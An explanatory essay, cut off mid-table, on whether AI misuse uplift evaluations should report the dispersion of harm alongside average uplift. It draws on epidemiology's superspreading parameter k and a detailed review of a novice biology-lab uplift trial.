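# Mean and variance in AI risk estimates: should evaluations report the dispersion of harm alongside average uplift?

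## What do average uplift and the dispersion of harm measure?

Developers usually test a new AI system before release to see whether it could help someone do serious harm, mainly with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These systems are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can explain a laboratory protocol or write code for breaking into a computer network. But much of that knowledge is also in textbooks and on the web, so a list of the dangerous information a model can provide doesn't show how much more dangerous the model makes anyone. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance at a task compared with the tools the person would otherwise use.

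Evaluations usually report uplift as an average over many people. An average leaves out dispersion, which is how widely a quantity varies around its mean across people, tasks or uses. Two AI systems with the same average uplift could differ greatly in whom they help and how much damage results.

### How a trial measures uplift

The standard method is the randomised controlled trial, which AI evaluators borrowed from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants either to a group that gets the AI system or to a control group that does the same task without it. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. If the results then differ by more than luck would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

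*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. The core sequence of tasks was finished by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group. This result applies to the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that those models often gave wrong advice, whereas 2026 models do better.

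Average uplift compares the mean result of people who use AI with that of a control group who don't, as either a difference or a ratio. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 3. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio as the main measure of "harmful capability uplift". When nobody in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a flag that the AI has created a new capability. The ratio is then infinite whether one person in a hundred succeeds with AI or all of them do.

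Average uplift depends on several choices in a trial's design. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run these trials and found that some control groups get only basic web search, while others get access to human experts. The trials therefore measure uplift against different baselines. Researchers must also decide what counts as a result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points along a protocol rather than reducing the study to one yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred.

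The word "uplift" implies improvement, but some trials find none, or find that people do worse with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" and warns that the average effect can be near zero even when some subgroups gain or lose a lot.

### Two deployments with the same mean

Two deployments can have the same average harm even when the harm is spread very differently across users. Suppose a company releases an AI system to 1,000 users, and someone could measure the harm each user causes with it in a common unit. In deployment A, every user causes 1 unit. In deployment B, ten users cause 100 units each and the other 990 cause none.

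Mean harm is total harm divided by the number of users. Total harm is 1,000 units in both deployments, so the mean is 1 unit per user in both.

The usual measure of dispersion is the variance, which is the average of each user's squared distance from the mean. Everyone in deployment A is at the mean, so the variance is 0. In deployment B, ten users are 99 units above the mean and the other 990 are 1 unit below it, so the squared distances add up to 10 × 9,801 + 990 × 1 = 99,000. Dividing by 1,000 users gives a variance of 99. Because variance is in squared units, which are hard to interpret, people often use its square root, the standard deviation. For deployment B, that is about 9.95 units of harm.

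| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who cause harm | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm caused by each of them | 1 | 100 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean harm per user | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 99 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | about 9.95 |

Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either deployment. But the mean of 1 accurately describes every user in deployment A and no user in deployment B.

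Variance is one of several measures of dispersion, and like the mean, it can be the same for quite different patterns of harm. Suppose that in a third deployment one user causes about 315 units of harm and each of the other 999 causes about 0.69. The mean is again 1 and the variance again 99, but the worst user causes about three times as much harm as anyone in deployment B, and every user causes some.

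### Dispersion and standard error

A careful report of an average includes a margin of error, which reflects uncertainty about the estimated mean but is easy to mistake for a measure of dispersion. The standard error measures this uncertainty as how far the estimate would typically fall from the true value if researchers repeated the study with new participants. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so it shrinks as the study grows. The standard deviation doesn't shrink in this way, because it measures how much people differ from one another, and adding participants doesn't reduce those differences.

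*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives an example in which 36 people have a mean blood sugar of 106 milligrams per decilitre and a standard deviation of 30. About 95% of individuals should therefore fall within two standard deviations of the mean, between 46 and 166. The standard error is 30 divided by the square root of 36, or 5, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean, two standard errors either side, is 96 to 116. The first range shows how much individuals vary, and the second shows how precisely the researchers know the average. With 3,600 people and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would narrow to 105–107, but the range for individuals would still be 46 to 166.

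The same arithmetic applies to deployment B if we treat its 1,000 users as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error is about 0.31, and the confidence interval for mean harm runs from roughly 0.37 to 1.63. With 100,000 users, the interval would narrow to 0.94 to 1.06. The evaluators would then know the mean almost exactly, but one user in a hundred would still be causing 100 units of harm.

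Even experts often confuse the two measures. A tutorial titled *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists this as one of the most frequent data-entry mistakes in such reviews. The way results are presented makes the problem worse. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw a finding drawn with only its margin of error could greatly overestimate the effect, while those who also saw how much individual outcomes varied judged it more accurately.

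A reader who knows the standard error of a simple mean and the number of participants can calculate the standard deviation. Average uplift, however, is a difference between two groups, and its confidence interval reflects how much results vary within each group. One person's uplift, called an individual effect, is the difference between that person's result with AI and their result without it. In a typical trial each participant is in only one group, so researchers see only one of those two results. The confidence interval around average uplift therefore gives no direct information about how much uplift varies from person to person.

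### What can vary

"Dispersion" is not much use as a word until one adds what is varying.

People differ in how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose productivity rose 15% on average with an AI assistant. Less experienced workers got most of the gain, while the most experienced had smaller gains and an occasional drop in quality. Prior skill doesn't explain all of the variation. In an experiment reported in *ComplLLM* (2026), people labelled conversations with and without hints from an AI. Their unaided accuracy was similar, but some improved dramatically with the AI's explanations while others barely improved. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that some people are better at using AI, and that this skill keeps changing as they practise.

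Uplift also varies between tasks, even for one person. The same customer-support workers gained more on rare problems than on familiar ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI roughly quadrupled novices' scores on one test about dangerous pathogens and made no clear difference on a long virology exercise. Some of the gap between any two such results is due to chance, which the standard error measures, and some is real. Statisticians can separate the two when they have enough experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools experiments on people working with AI, using a model that estimates sampling error and true variation between experiments separately.

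Results also vary when the same person uses a language model repeatedly, because the model can answer the same request differently each time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examines AI agents that operate websites on their own, and notes that two runs of the same agent can have nearly the same overall success rate but succeed on different tasks. Those agents had no human partner, so the finding applies to human users only by analogy, but a person asking a model for help would probably face the same kind of variation.

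Whether success varies between people or between attempts affects how many people eventually succeed. Suppose 10% of attempts at a harmful task succeed. If every person has an independent 10% chance on each attempt, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead one person in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, only 10% of people succeed even after ten attempts each. A trial that gave each participant one attempt would produce the same average in both cases.

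Finally, successes differ in severity. One intruder locks the files of a small shop and another shuts down a hospital's network. Both would count as successes in a trial that scored only whether the break-in worked.

### From uplift to harm

Uplift is a change in what a person can do, whereas severity is how bad any resulting harm is. A chemistry student who learns from an AI how to make a poison has gained an ability, but nobody has been harmed yet, and in nearly every such case nobody will be.

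For harm to occur, someone has to intend it, attempt it and succeed, and the resulting harm can be more or less severe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quantifies nearly the same sequence: how many people carry out a given type of attack, how often each of them tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the four gives expected harm per year. With 200 attackers, two attempts each per year, a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, expected harm is $20 million per year.

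AI can affect any of these four factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of cyberattacks, distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks), and target uplift (the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims). In the example above, an AI that doubled the chance of success would raise expected harm to $40 million. An AI that left the chance of success unchanged but let each attacker make ten attempts a year would raise it to $100 million, yet a trial that allowed each participant one attempt would find no uplift. For real attacks, the inputs are largely guesses. The companion study takes its estimates of AI's effect from experts and from language models standing in for experts, and it advises against using the exact figures for decisions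 yet.

A trial covers only part of this sequence. Its participants attempt the task because researchers ask them to, so it can't measure intent and usually measures little about how often people would try. Researchers also can't recruit actual terrorists. Paskov and colleagues note that trials use students or professionals as stand-ins, and that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects.

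The dispersion of harm can therefore differ from the dispersion of uplift. Deployment B could arise if the AI helped all 1,000 users equally but only ten of them meant any harm. It could also arise if a hundred users meant harm and the AI made a decisive difference to ten of them. The pattern of harm is identical in the two cases, but a trial on ordinary volunteers might find equal uplift in the first and very unequal uplift in the second.

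Epidemiologists have dealt with a problem that looks similar. They describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the mean number of people one case infects, and often add a second number, k, to describe how unequally cases infect others. Nobody seems to have fully worked out whether the same reasoning applies to AI uplift. Should evaluations of AI misuse report the dispersion of harm alongside average uplift? If so, can anyone measure it, and with which statistic?

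## Why do epidemiologists describe an outbreak with two numbers?

Epidemiologists write the reproduction number as R, or as R0 when everyone is still susceptible, as at the start of an outbreak of a new disease. If R0 is 2, each case leads to two more on average, so the outbreak grows. If R is below 1, each round of infections is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out.

Diseases with similar R0 values can behave very differently. *Beyond R0* (Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues, 2020) compares the 1918 influenza with the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Both had an R0 between 1 and 2, yet Ebola infected about a thousandth as many people. Better healthcare and changes in behaviour explain part of the gap, but the two diseases also spread differently. Most people with Ebola infected nobody, while a few infected more than ten others.

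Ecologists had long used k, the dispersion parameter, to describe how unevenly parasites are spread among their hosts. In 2005 James Lloyd-Smith and three colleagues used it to describe how disease spreads from person to person, in the *Nature* paper *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*. Most later work on the subject starts from their model.

### A model in which cases differ

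Simpler models give every infected person the same expected number of infections, R0. The actual numbers still vary because transmission is partly luck. In these models they follow a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent chance events and has a variance equal to its mean. With an R0 of 3, about 5% of cases infect nobody and fewer than 1 in 200 infect more than eight people.

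Lloyd-Smith and colleagues let the expected number of infections differ from person to person. A nurse who sheds a lot of virus on a crowded ward might infect twenty people on average, while someone who falls ill alone at home might infect almost none. The model draws each person's expected number from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers, with mean R0 and dispersion parameter k. It then draws the actual number of infections from a Poisson distribution with that expected number as its mean. Across all cases, the number of infections then follows a negative binomial distribution.

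The variance of the negative binomial distribution is R0 + R0²/k, or R0(1 + R0/k). The first term comes from luck, as in the Poisson model, and the second comes from differences between people. A smaller k means larger differences. The second term dominates when k is small and vanishes when k is very large, which leaves the Poisson distribution.

For SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated k at 0.16 and R0 at 1.63. With those values, the expected number of people a case infects is below one for about 73% of cases and above eight for about 6%.

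The paper also defined a superspreader relative to R0, as someone who infects more people than 99% of cases would if luck were the only source of variation. With an R0 of 3, that means nine or more. Superspreaders are most common at intermediate values of k, roughly between 0.1 and 1. They are rarer when k is large, because hardly anyone's expected number of onward infections is far above the mean, and when k is extremely small, because a tiny number of people cause nearly all transmission. Taube, Miller and Drake (2022), in *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, found this pattern in records of real outbreaks.

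### Why unequal spread makes outbreaks die out

Suppose one infected person arrives in a city. Even if R0 is well above 1, the outbreak may die out, because that person may infect nobody, or a few people who infect nobody else. Epidemiologists calculate the chance of this with a branching process, a model in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases drawn from the same distribution.

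Call the probability that the outbreak dies out q. If the first case infects two people, the outbreak dies out only if both of their chains of infection do, which has probability q². If the first case infects n people, the probability is qⁿ. Averaging over all possible values of n gives the equation

q = g(q),

where g(q) is the sum of qⁿ over every n, with each term weighted by the probability that a case infects exactly n people. For the negative binomial distribution,

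g(q) = (1 + (R0/k)(1 − q))^(−k).

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. When R0 is 1 or less, it is the only solution between 0 and 1, so the outbreak is certain to end. When R0 is above 1, a smaller solution also exists, and it is the extinction probability. The table gives this probability for a disease with an R0 of 3.

| Individual variation | Variance in infections per case | Cases that infect nobody | Probability that an outbreak from one case dies out |
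|---|---|---|---|
| None (Poisson) | 3 | 5% | 0.06 |
| k = 1 | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |
| k = 0.16, the SARS estimate | 59 | 62% | 0.76 |

The mean is 3 in every row. With no individual variation, a single case almost always starts a large outbreak. With as much variation as SARS had, three outbreaks in four die out on their own, usually because the first case infects nobody.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues describe outbreaks of a highly variable disease as rarer but more explosive. The outbreaks that survive grow faster, partly because fewer of them must account for the same average number of cases. With an R0 of 3, the expected number of cases in the third round of infections is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, whatever k is. Without individual variation, about 94% of outbreaks are still going by then, so they average about 29 new cases in that round. With k at 0.16, only about 26% are still going, mostly those in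 which a superspreader turned up early, and they must average about 106 new cases to keep the overall mean at 27.

The disease is much less likely to die out if it keeps arriving. If ten infected people come to the city separately, the probability that all ten chains die out is 0.76¹⁰, or about 0.06. So ten arrivals of a disease as variable as SARS are about as dangerous as one arrival of a disease with the same R0 and no individual variation.

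This argument depends on infections coming from earlier infections. A chain with no active cases can't restart, so if the early cases happen to infect no one else, the later ones never occur. If harms only add up across people, without one causing another, there is no chain to break and nothing corresponds to q. Anyone applying the argument to AI misuse therefore has to ask whether one misuse leads to others.

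### Controlling a disease that spreads unequally

Health authorities can halve R in different ways, and k helps explain why some are more likely than others to end an outbreak. If a disease has an R0 of 3 and a k of 1, an outbreak from one case has a 0.33 probability of dying out. If everyone wears a mask that halves the number of people they infect, R falls to 1.5, k stays at 1, and that probability rises to 0.67. If the authorities instead find a random half of all cases and isolate them completely, R also falls to 1.5, but the probability rises to 0.83, because more people infect nobody and so there is more variation around the same mean.

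Authorities can do better still if they know whom to isolate. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that focusing half of the control effort on the most infectious 20% of cases could be up to three times as effective as applying the same effort at random. The gain depends on how much transmission the top group causes. If 10% of cases cause 80% of infections and R0 is 2.5, preventing every infection from that 10% would lower R to 0.5 and end the outbreak, while doing the same for a random 10% would lower it only to 2.25.

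That calculation assumes that the authorities can recognise superspreaders before they infect anyone. A small k means that a few cases cause much of the transmission, but the authorities still have to find out what those cases have in common. It might be a crowded workplace, a late diagnosis, or a biological trait that no one can see.

### COVID-19 and the size of epidemics

The second number, dispersion, became prominent in early 2020 because the first, R0, didn't fit what governments were seeing. Estimates put the R0 of COVID-19 between 2 and 3, yet many countries had imported cases and almost no local ones. By 27 February, the United States had confirmed 56 imported cases and 2 local ones, while Italy had confirmed 3 imported cases and 121 local ones.

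Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020) used this contrast to estimate k in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*. They used the numbers of imported and local cases in 43 countries to find the value of k that made such a mixture of large and small outbreaks most likely. For an R0 of 2.5, k was about 0.1, with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.2. At that value, about 10% of cases cause 80% of infections. A model with no individual variation fitted the data clearly worse.

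The contrast between countries may also have arisen because border officials screened or quarantined travellers, who then infected fewer people, or because some countries missed more cases than others. Endo and colleagues checked both possibilities. Assuming that travellers infected fewer people raised the estimate of k slightly, and in simulations undercounting was unlikely to make the estimate too low. A harder problem was that 36 of the 43 outbreaks were still going, so the researchers could treat those counts only as lower limits on the final sizes. R0 also remained very uncertain, with a range of 1.4 to 12 when they estimated it together with k.

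Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues argue that k also affects how many people an epidemic eventually infects. The standard formula, from the 1920s, assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that luck is the only source of variation. The share of the population infected, z, then solves z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z), so a larger R0 always means a larger epidemic. An R0 of 2.5 gives 89%. The researchers replaced even mixing with a network in which some people have many more contacts than others, and found that a disease with a lower R0 can then cause a larger epidemic than one with a higher R0.

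A disease with a higher R0 can also be less likely to start a large outbreak. A disease with an R0 of 1.5 and no individual variation has a 58% chance of starting one from a single case, compared with 24% for a disease with an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.16.

In their equation, a higher mean makes a disease more likely to spread and a higher variance makes it less likely, but skewness and kurtosis also matter. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a given mean and variance, a disease spreads more reliably if the variation comes mainly from people who infect more than average. Kurtosis measures how far the variation comes from rare extremes. Higher kurtosis makes spread less likely, because an outbreak may die out before any of the rare extremes occurs. Two diseases with the same mean and variance could therefore differ in how easily they spread. The negative binomial can't represent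 this difference, because fixing R0 and k also fixes every other feature of the distribution.

The evidence that k predicts the final size is limited. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues compared the two methods on six outbreaks and found that the standard formula consistently predicted too many infections, while theirs came closer. But six outbreaks is a small sample, and the estimates of R0, k and final size often came from different populations. The COVID-19 prediction seemed accurate only because it was compared with early data. It was close to the 14% and 15% infection rates in two surveys, one in a German municipality and one among women giving birth at two hospitals, when the epidemic was only a few months old. The virus went on to infect most people in many countries.

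In the network, the people who infect many others are also the most likely to catch the disease, because they have the most contacts. They catch it early and become immune, and the disease then has to spread among people with fewer contacts. If people instead differ only in how infectious they are, and are all equally easy to infect, k still changes the chance that a large epidemic starts, but not the share of the population it infects, because individual differences average out over thousands of cases. The claim that k changes the chance of an outbreak is therefore better supported than the claim that it changes the size of a large one.

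### What k leaves unchanged

When R is below 1, every outbreak ends by itself, and its expected size doesn't depend on k. One case leads on average to R cases in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. Counting the first case, the mean outbreak size is therefore 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is 0.5, the mean is 2 cases.

The variance of the outbreak's size does depend on k. It is σ²/(1 − R)³, where σ² is the variance in the number of people one case infects. With R = 0.5 again and Poisson spread, σ² is 0.5, so the variance of the outbreak's size is 0.5/0.5³ = 4. With the same R and k = 0.1, σ² is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5/0.1) = 3, so the variance of the outbreak's size is 3/0.5³ = 24.

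| R = 0.5 | Poisson spread | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean outbreak size | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of outbreak size | 4 | 24 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | about 4.9 |
| Outbreaks that end with the first case | 61% | 84% |

A hospital planning for a single outbreak would care about the difference, because a very large outbreak is more likely when k = 0.1. A government that only wanted to estimate total cases over many years of such outbreaks could ignore k, because it should expect 2,000 cases from 1,000 separate introductions either way.

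The threshold for control doesn't depend on k either. Bringing an R0 of 3 below 1 requires preventing more than two-thirds of infections. Greater variation can make that easier if the authorities can find the people likely to infect many others.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, show how a mean that ignores k can still mislead people who rely on it. They studied 209 monkeypox cases, in 147 chains of transmission, recorded between 1980 and 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. People mostly caught the disease from animals and passed it on only in short chains. Since 62 of the 209 people caught it from another person, the best estimate of R is 62/209, or 0.30, which can be calculated without k.

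But suppose health officials later see an unusually long chain and wonder whether the virus has become more contagious. With the researchers' estimates of R and k, there is a 95% chance that the largest of 100 chains will have fewer than 17 cases. If the officials assumed no individual variation, the cut-off would be 10. They would then investigate chains of 12 or 15 cases as signs of a dangerous change, when superspreading could easily have produced them. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also simulated 100 new chains at a time from a virus that hadn't changed, and tested whether R appeared to differ from its 1980s value. When they estimated k from the data, the test wrongly found a change about 5% of the time, which is the error rate it was designed to have. When they fixed k at two different wrong values, the error rate was 11% for one and 16% for the other. The average estimate of R was still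 right in each case, but the wrong k made the researchers too confident in it.

### Reporting the cases that infect nobody

To estimate k directly, outbreak investigators need to know how many people each case infected, and they seldom do. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues therefore proposed in 2005 that outbreak reports include the share of cases that infect nobody, alongside R0. In the negative binomial model this share is (1 + R0/k)^(−k), so investigators can calculate k from R0 and the share. If R0 is 3, for example, k is 1 when 25% of cases infect nobody and 0.16 when 62% do.

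The share of cases that infect nobody is easier to measure than the number of people each case infects, because investigators need to establish only whether any infection followed. Readers can understand the share without knowing what a negative binomial distribution is, and it remains true if that distribution turns out to be the wrong one. But it doesn't show how many people the worst superspreaders infect. Two diseases could have the same R0 and the same share, while the worst superspreader infects 20 people with one and 200 with the other, if the second has a fatter tail than the negative binomial allows.

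The main weakness of measuring the share of people who infect nobody is that these people are also the easiest to miss, because an isolated case creates no cluster to attract attention. Suppose that R0 is 3 and k is 0.16, and that investigators overlook half of the people who infected nobody. The share they report falls from 62% to 45%. Their estimate of R0 rises from 3 to about 4.3, because the people they missed would have pulled the average down. Their estimate of k rises from 0.16 to about 0.29, which makes transmission look more evenly spread across people than it is.

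### Why k is hard to estimate

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues collected published estimates of R0 and k for several diseases. The intervals for k in the table are 90% for SARS and smallpox and 95% for the other diseases.

| Disease | R0 | k | Interval for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.04–0.2 |
| SARS, 2003 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.11–0.64 |
| MERS, 2013 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09–1.24 |
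| Smallpox, Europe, 1958–73 | 3.19 | 0.37 | 0.26–0.69 |
| Influenza, Baltimore, 1918 | 1.77 | 0.94 | 0.59–1.72 |
| Influenza, Italy, 2009 | 1.32 | 8.09 | 5.17–11.79 |

The estimates separate the 2009 influenza from the coronaviruses quite clearly, but they are much less useful for ranking the coronaviruses. Even for SARS, the best-known example of superspreading, the interval for k is wide enough to change the conclusions. With an R0 of 3, the probability that an outbreak dies out is 0.82 if k is 0.11 and 0.44 if k is 0.64.

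Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, tested how accurately the usual method estimates k. He simulated 10,000 datasets for each combination of mean, k and sample size, and compared the estimates with the true values. Small samples tended to give estimates of k that were too high, because superspreaders are rare and a small sample often contains none, which makes its cases look alike. For k up to 1, estimates were accurate with samples of 100 or more cases but unreliable with samples of 10. The confidence intervals were also too narrow in most of the simulations, and when they missed the true value they nearly always lay above it.

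More data doesn't correct every error. When Lloyd-Smith left out some of the people who infected nobody, estimates of the dispersion parameter k were still too high in large samples, and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Leaving out infections at random caused much less error.

He had also expected problems because researchers study outbreaks that grew large enough to notice, which are the ones likely to contain an early superspreader. This selection distorted estimates of the mean more than estimates of k. When the true mean was 0.5, the typical estimate from such outbreaks was above 1, which would make a disease that was bound to die out look capable of causing an epidemic.

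Most of these errors make spread look more equal than it is, but two others make it look less equal. Lloyd-Smith notes that pooling different groups of people usually gives a lower k than the average k of the separate groups. Taube and colleagues point out that when investigators can't tell who infected someone, they may blame a known superspreader.

Taube and colleagues' database shows how much can depend on a single assumption. They collected 382 published transmission trees, which are diagrams of who infected whom, and estimated k from the 39 that had at least 20 cases and two rounds of infection. Every tree ends in "terminal cases", people with no recorded infections after them. Some of these people infected nobody, but others may have infected people whom the investigators never traced.

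When the researchers took the trees as complete, the median k was 0.06 for SARS, 0.14 for COVID-19 and 0.24 for MERS. When they left out the terminal cases, the estimates rose about tenfold. SARS went from 0.06 to 0.87, and MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer showed the high variation that a k below 1 indicates. Leaving out every terminal case is an extreme assumption, since it implies that every case infects at least one person. Taube and colleagues expect the true values to lie between the two sets of estimates, as most published figures do. But that range is wide, and we can't tell from the trees where a given outbreak falls within it.

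Researchers can estimate k without tracing individual infections by using the final sizes of many outbreaks, as Endo and colleagues did, but the estimate is less precise. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith used both methods on the same monkeypox outbreaks. Sizes alone gave a k of 0.36, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 2.57, while records of who infected whom gave 0.33, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.75. Methods for analysing outbreak sizes are still being developed. *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multi-type Galton-Watson process* (Okada and Nishiura, 2026) shows how to calculate the distribution of sizes when there are several types of case, and discusses how the data may not be enough to determine a model's parameters if the analysis doesn't account for the outbreaks having ended.

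The model's assumptions can also fail. A branching process treats each case as an independent draw, so a superspreader's contacts should be no more likely than anyone else's to become superspreaders. Taube and colleagues found that superspreaders infected other superspreaders more often than expected by chance in 12 of the 18 trees they could check, perhaps because people who go to crowded events infect others who do the same. R also changed within outbreaks. It was below 1 in the second half of every tree they split in two, possibly because people had begun to take precautions or because investigators followed later cases less closely.

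Estimates of k for COVID-19 vary widely. Endo and colleagues estimated it at 0.1, while a study that traced contacts in Shenzhen, China, put it at 0.58, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.18. Endo and colleagues suggest that the contact tracers may have missed superspreading events, which would have raised the Shenzhen estimate. Under either estimate, some people infected far more others than most did. But with an R0 of 2.5, a single imported case has about a 14% chance of starting a large outbreak if k is 0.1, and about a 48% chance if k is 0.58.

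## What do uplift studies report now?

Researchers who run uplift trials record a result for every participant but mostly publish each group's average, with a confidence interval. Readers who want to know how much results varied have to look in the charts, the subgroup tests and the details of the statistical models. Most of what they find there describes how well participants did, which is easier to observe than how much AI helped each of them.

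### Novices in a laboratory

Early public trials, such as those that OpenAI and the research organisation RAND published in 2024, mostly had people look up or plan biological work in writing. Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry it out, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

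The main result was that four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Completed, internet only | Completed, with AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
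| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of AI users would complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure).

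AI helped most clearly with growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison of regular attendees is weaker than the main one because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment.

When a result is yes-or-no, the success rate already determines the variance. If a share p of people succeed, the variance is p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 for the AI group's core tasks. To learn more about spread, researchers need results with more than two values or comparisons between different kinds of people, and Hong and colleagues have some of both.

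The researchers split four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, so AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Among people who passed the pipetting test, the median number of attempts was eight without AI and five with it. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) was apparently nine without AI and four with it. AI may therefore have narrowed the differences between people on that task, although these figures leave out everyone who never passed.

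Hong and colleagues tested directly whether AI helped some people more than others, but only for cell culture, because too few people completed the later tasks. They looked at nonverbal reasoning, prior biology experience, prior experience with language models, and how often people searched YouTube. None of the four made a statistically significant difference to AI's effect.

These tests were too imprecise to establish that AI helped everyone equally. The best estimate for prior experience with language models was that each additional standard deviation multiplied AI's odds ratio by 0.57, where 1 would mean that experience made no difference. By this estimate, if AI doubled the odds of success for someone with average experience, it would multiply them by about 3.5 for someone one standard deviation below average and by 1.14 for someone one standard deviation above. But the 95% interval around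 0.57 runs from 0.28 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with an even larger difference between people or with none.

The participants were also quite similar. All were novices, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. A deployed model has far more varied users, so its effects could vary more than they would in a trial like this.

Over eight weeks, each person's AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The AI group's average covers everyone who had access, including people who barely used it. Heavier users weren't clearly better at growing cells, but this doesn't show that using the AI more was useless. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit.

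The best-known estimate from the trial comes from a model that the researchers fitted to pooled data from all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is a prediction for a new task and doesn't show how uplift varies across people. It combines uncertainty about the average with variation between tasks, and the interval alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

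In this model, each participant has a skill level and AI's effect can differ between tasks, but Hong and colleagues don't describe letting that effect differ between people. Skill clearly did vary, since models that included it predicted results much better than models that didn't. However, a model in which people differ only in skill can't be used to detect whether AI helps some of them more than others.

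The model can still produce different amounts of uplift for different people, because it works with odds. If AI doubles everyone's odds, someone with a 5% chance of success gains 4.5 percentage points, reaching 9.5%, while someone with a 50% chance gains 17 points, reaching 67%. The formula produces this variation even if the researchers have no evidence that AI affects people differently.

### Why the novices failed

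Bad help is only one reason a novice might fail at a task. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published a reanalysis of the AI group's laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. They focused on molecular cloning. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and the right method for joining them. These choices require analyzing genetic sequences but no manual skill, so a language model ought to be able to help.

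The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to make the right DNA, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces people had used in their last attempt and reached a different conclusion.

| Outcome in the cloning task, AI group | People |
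|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
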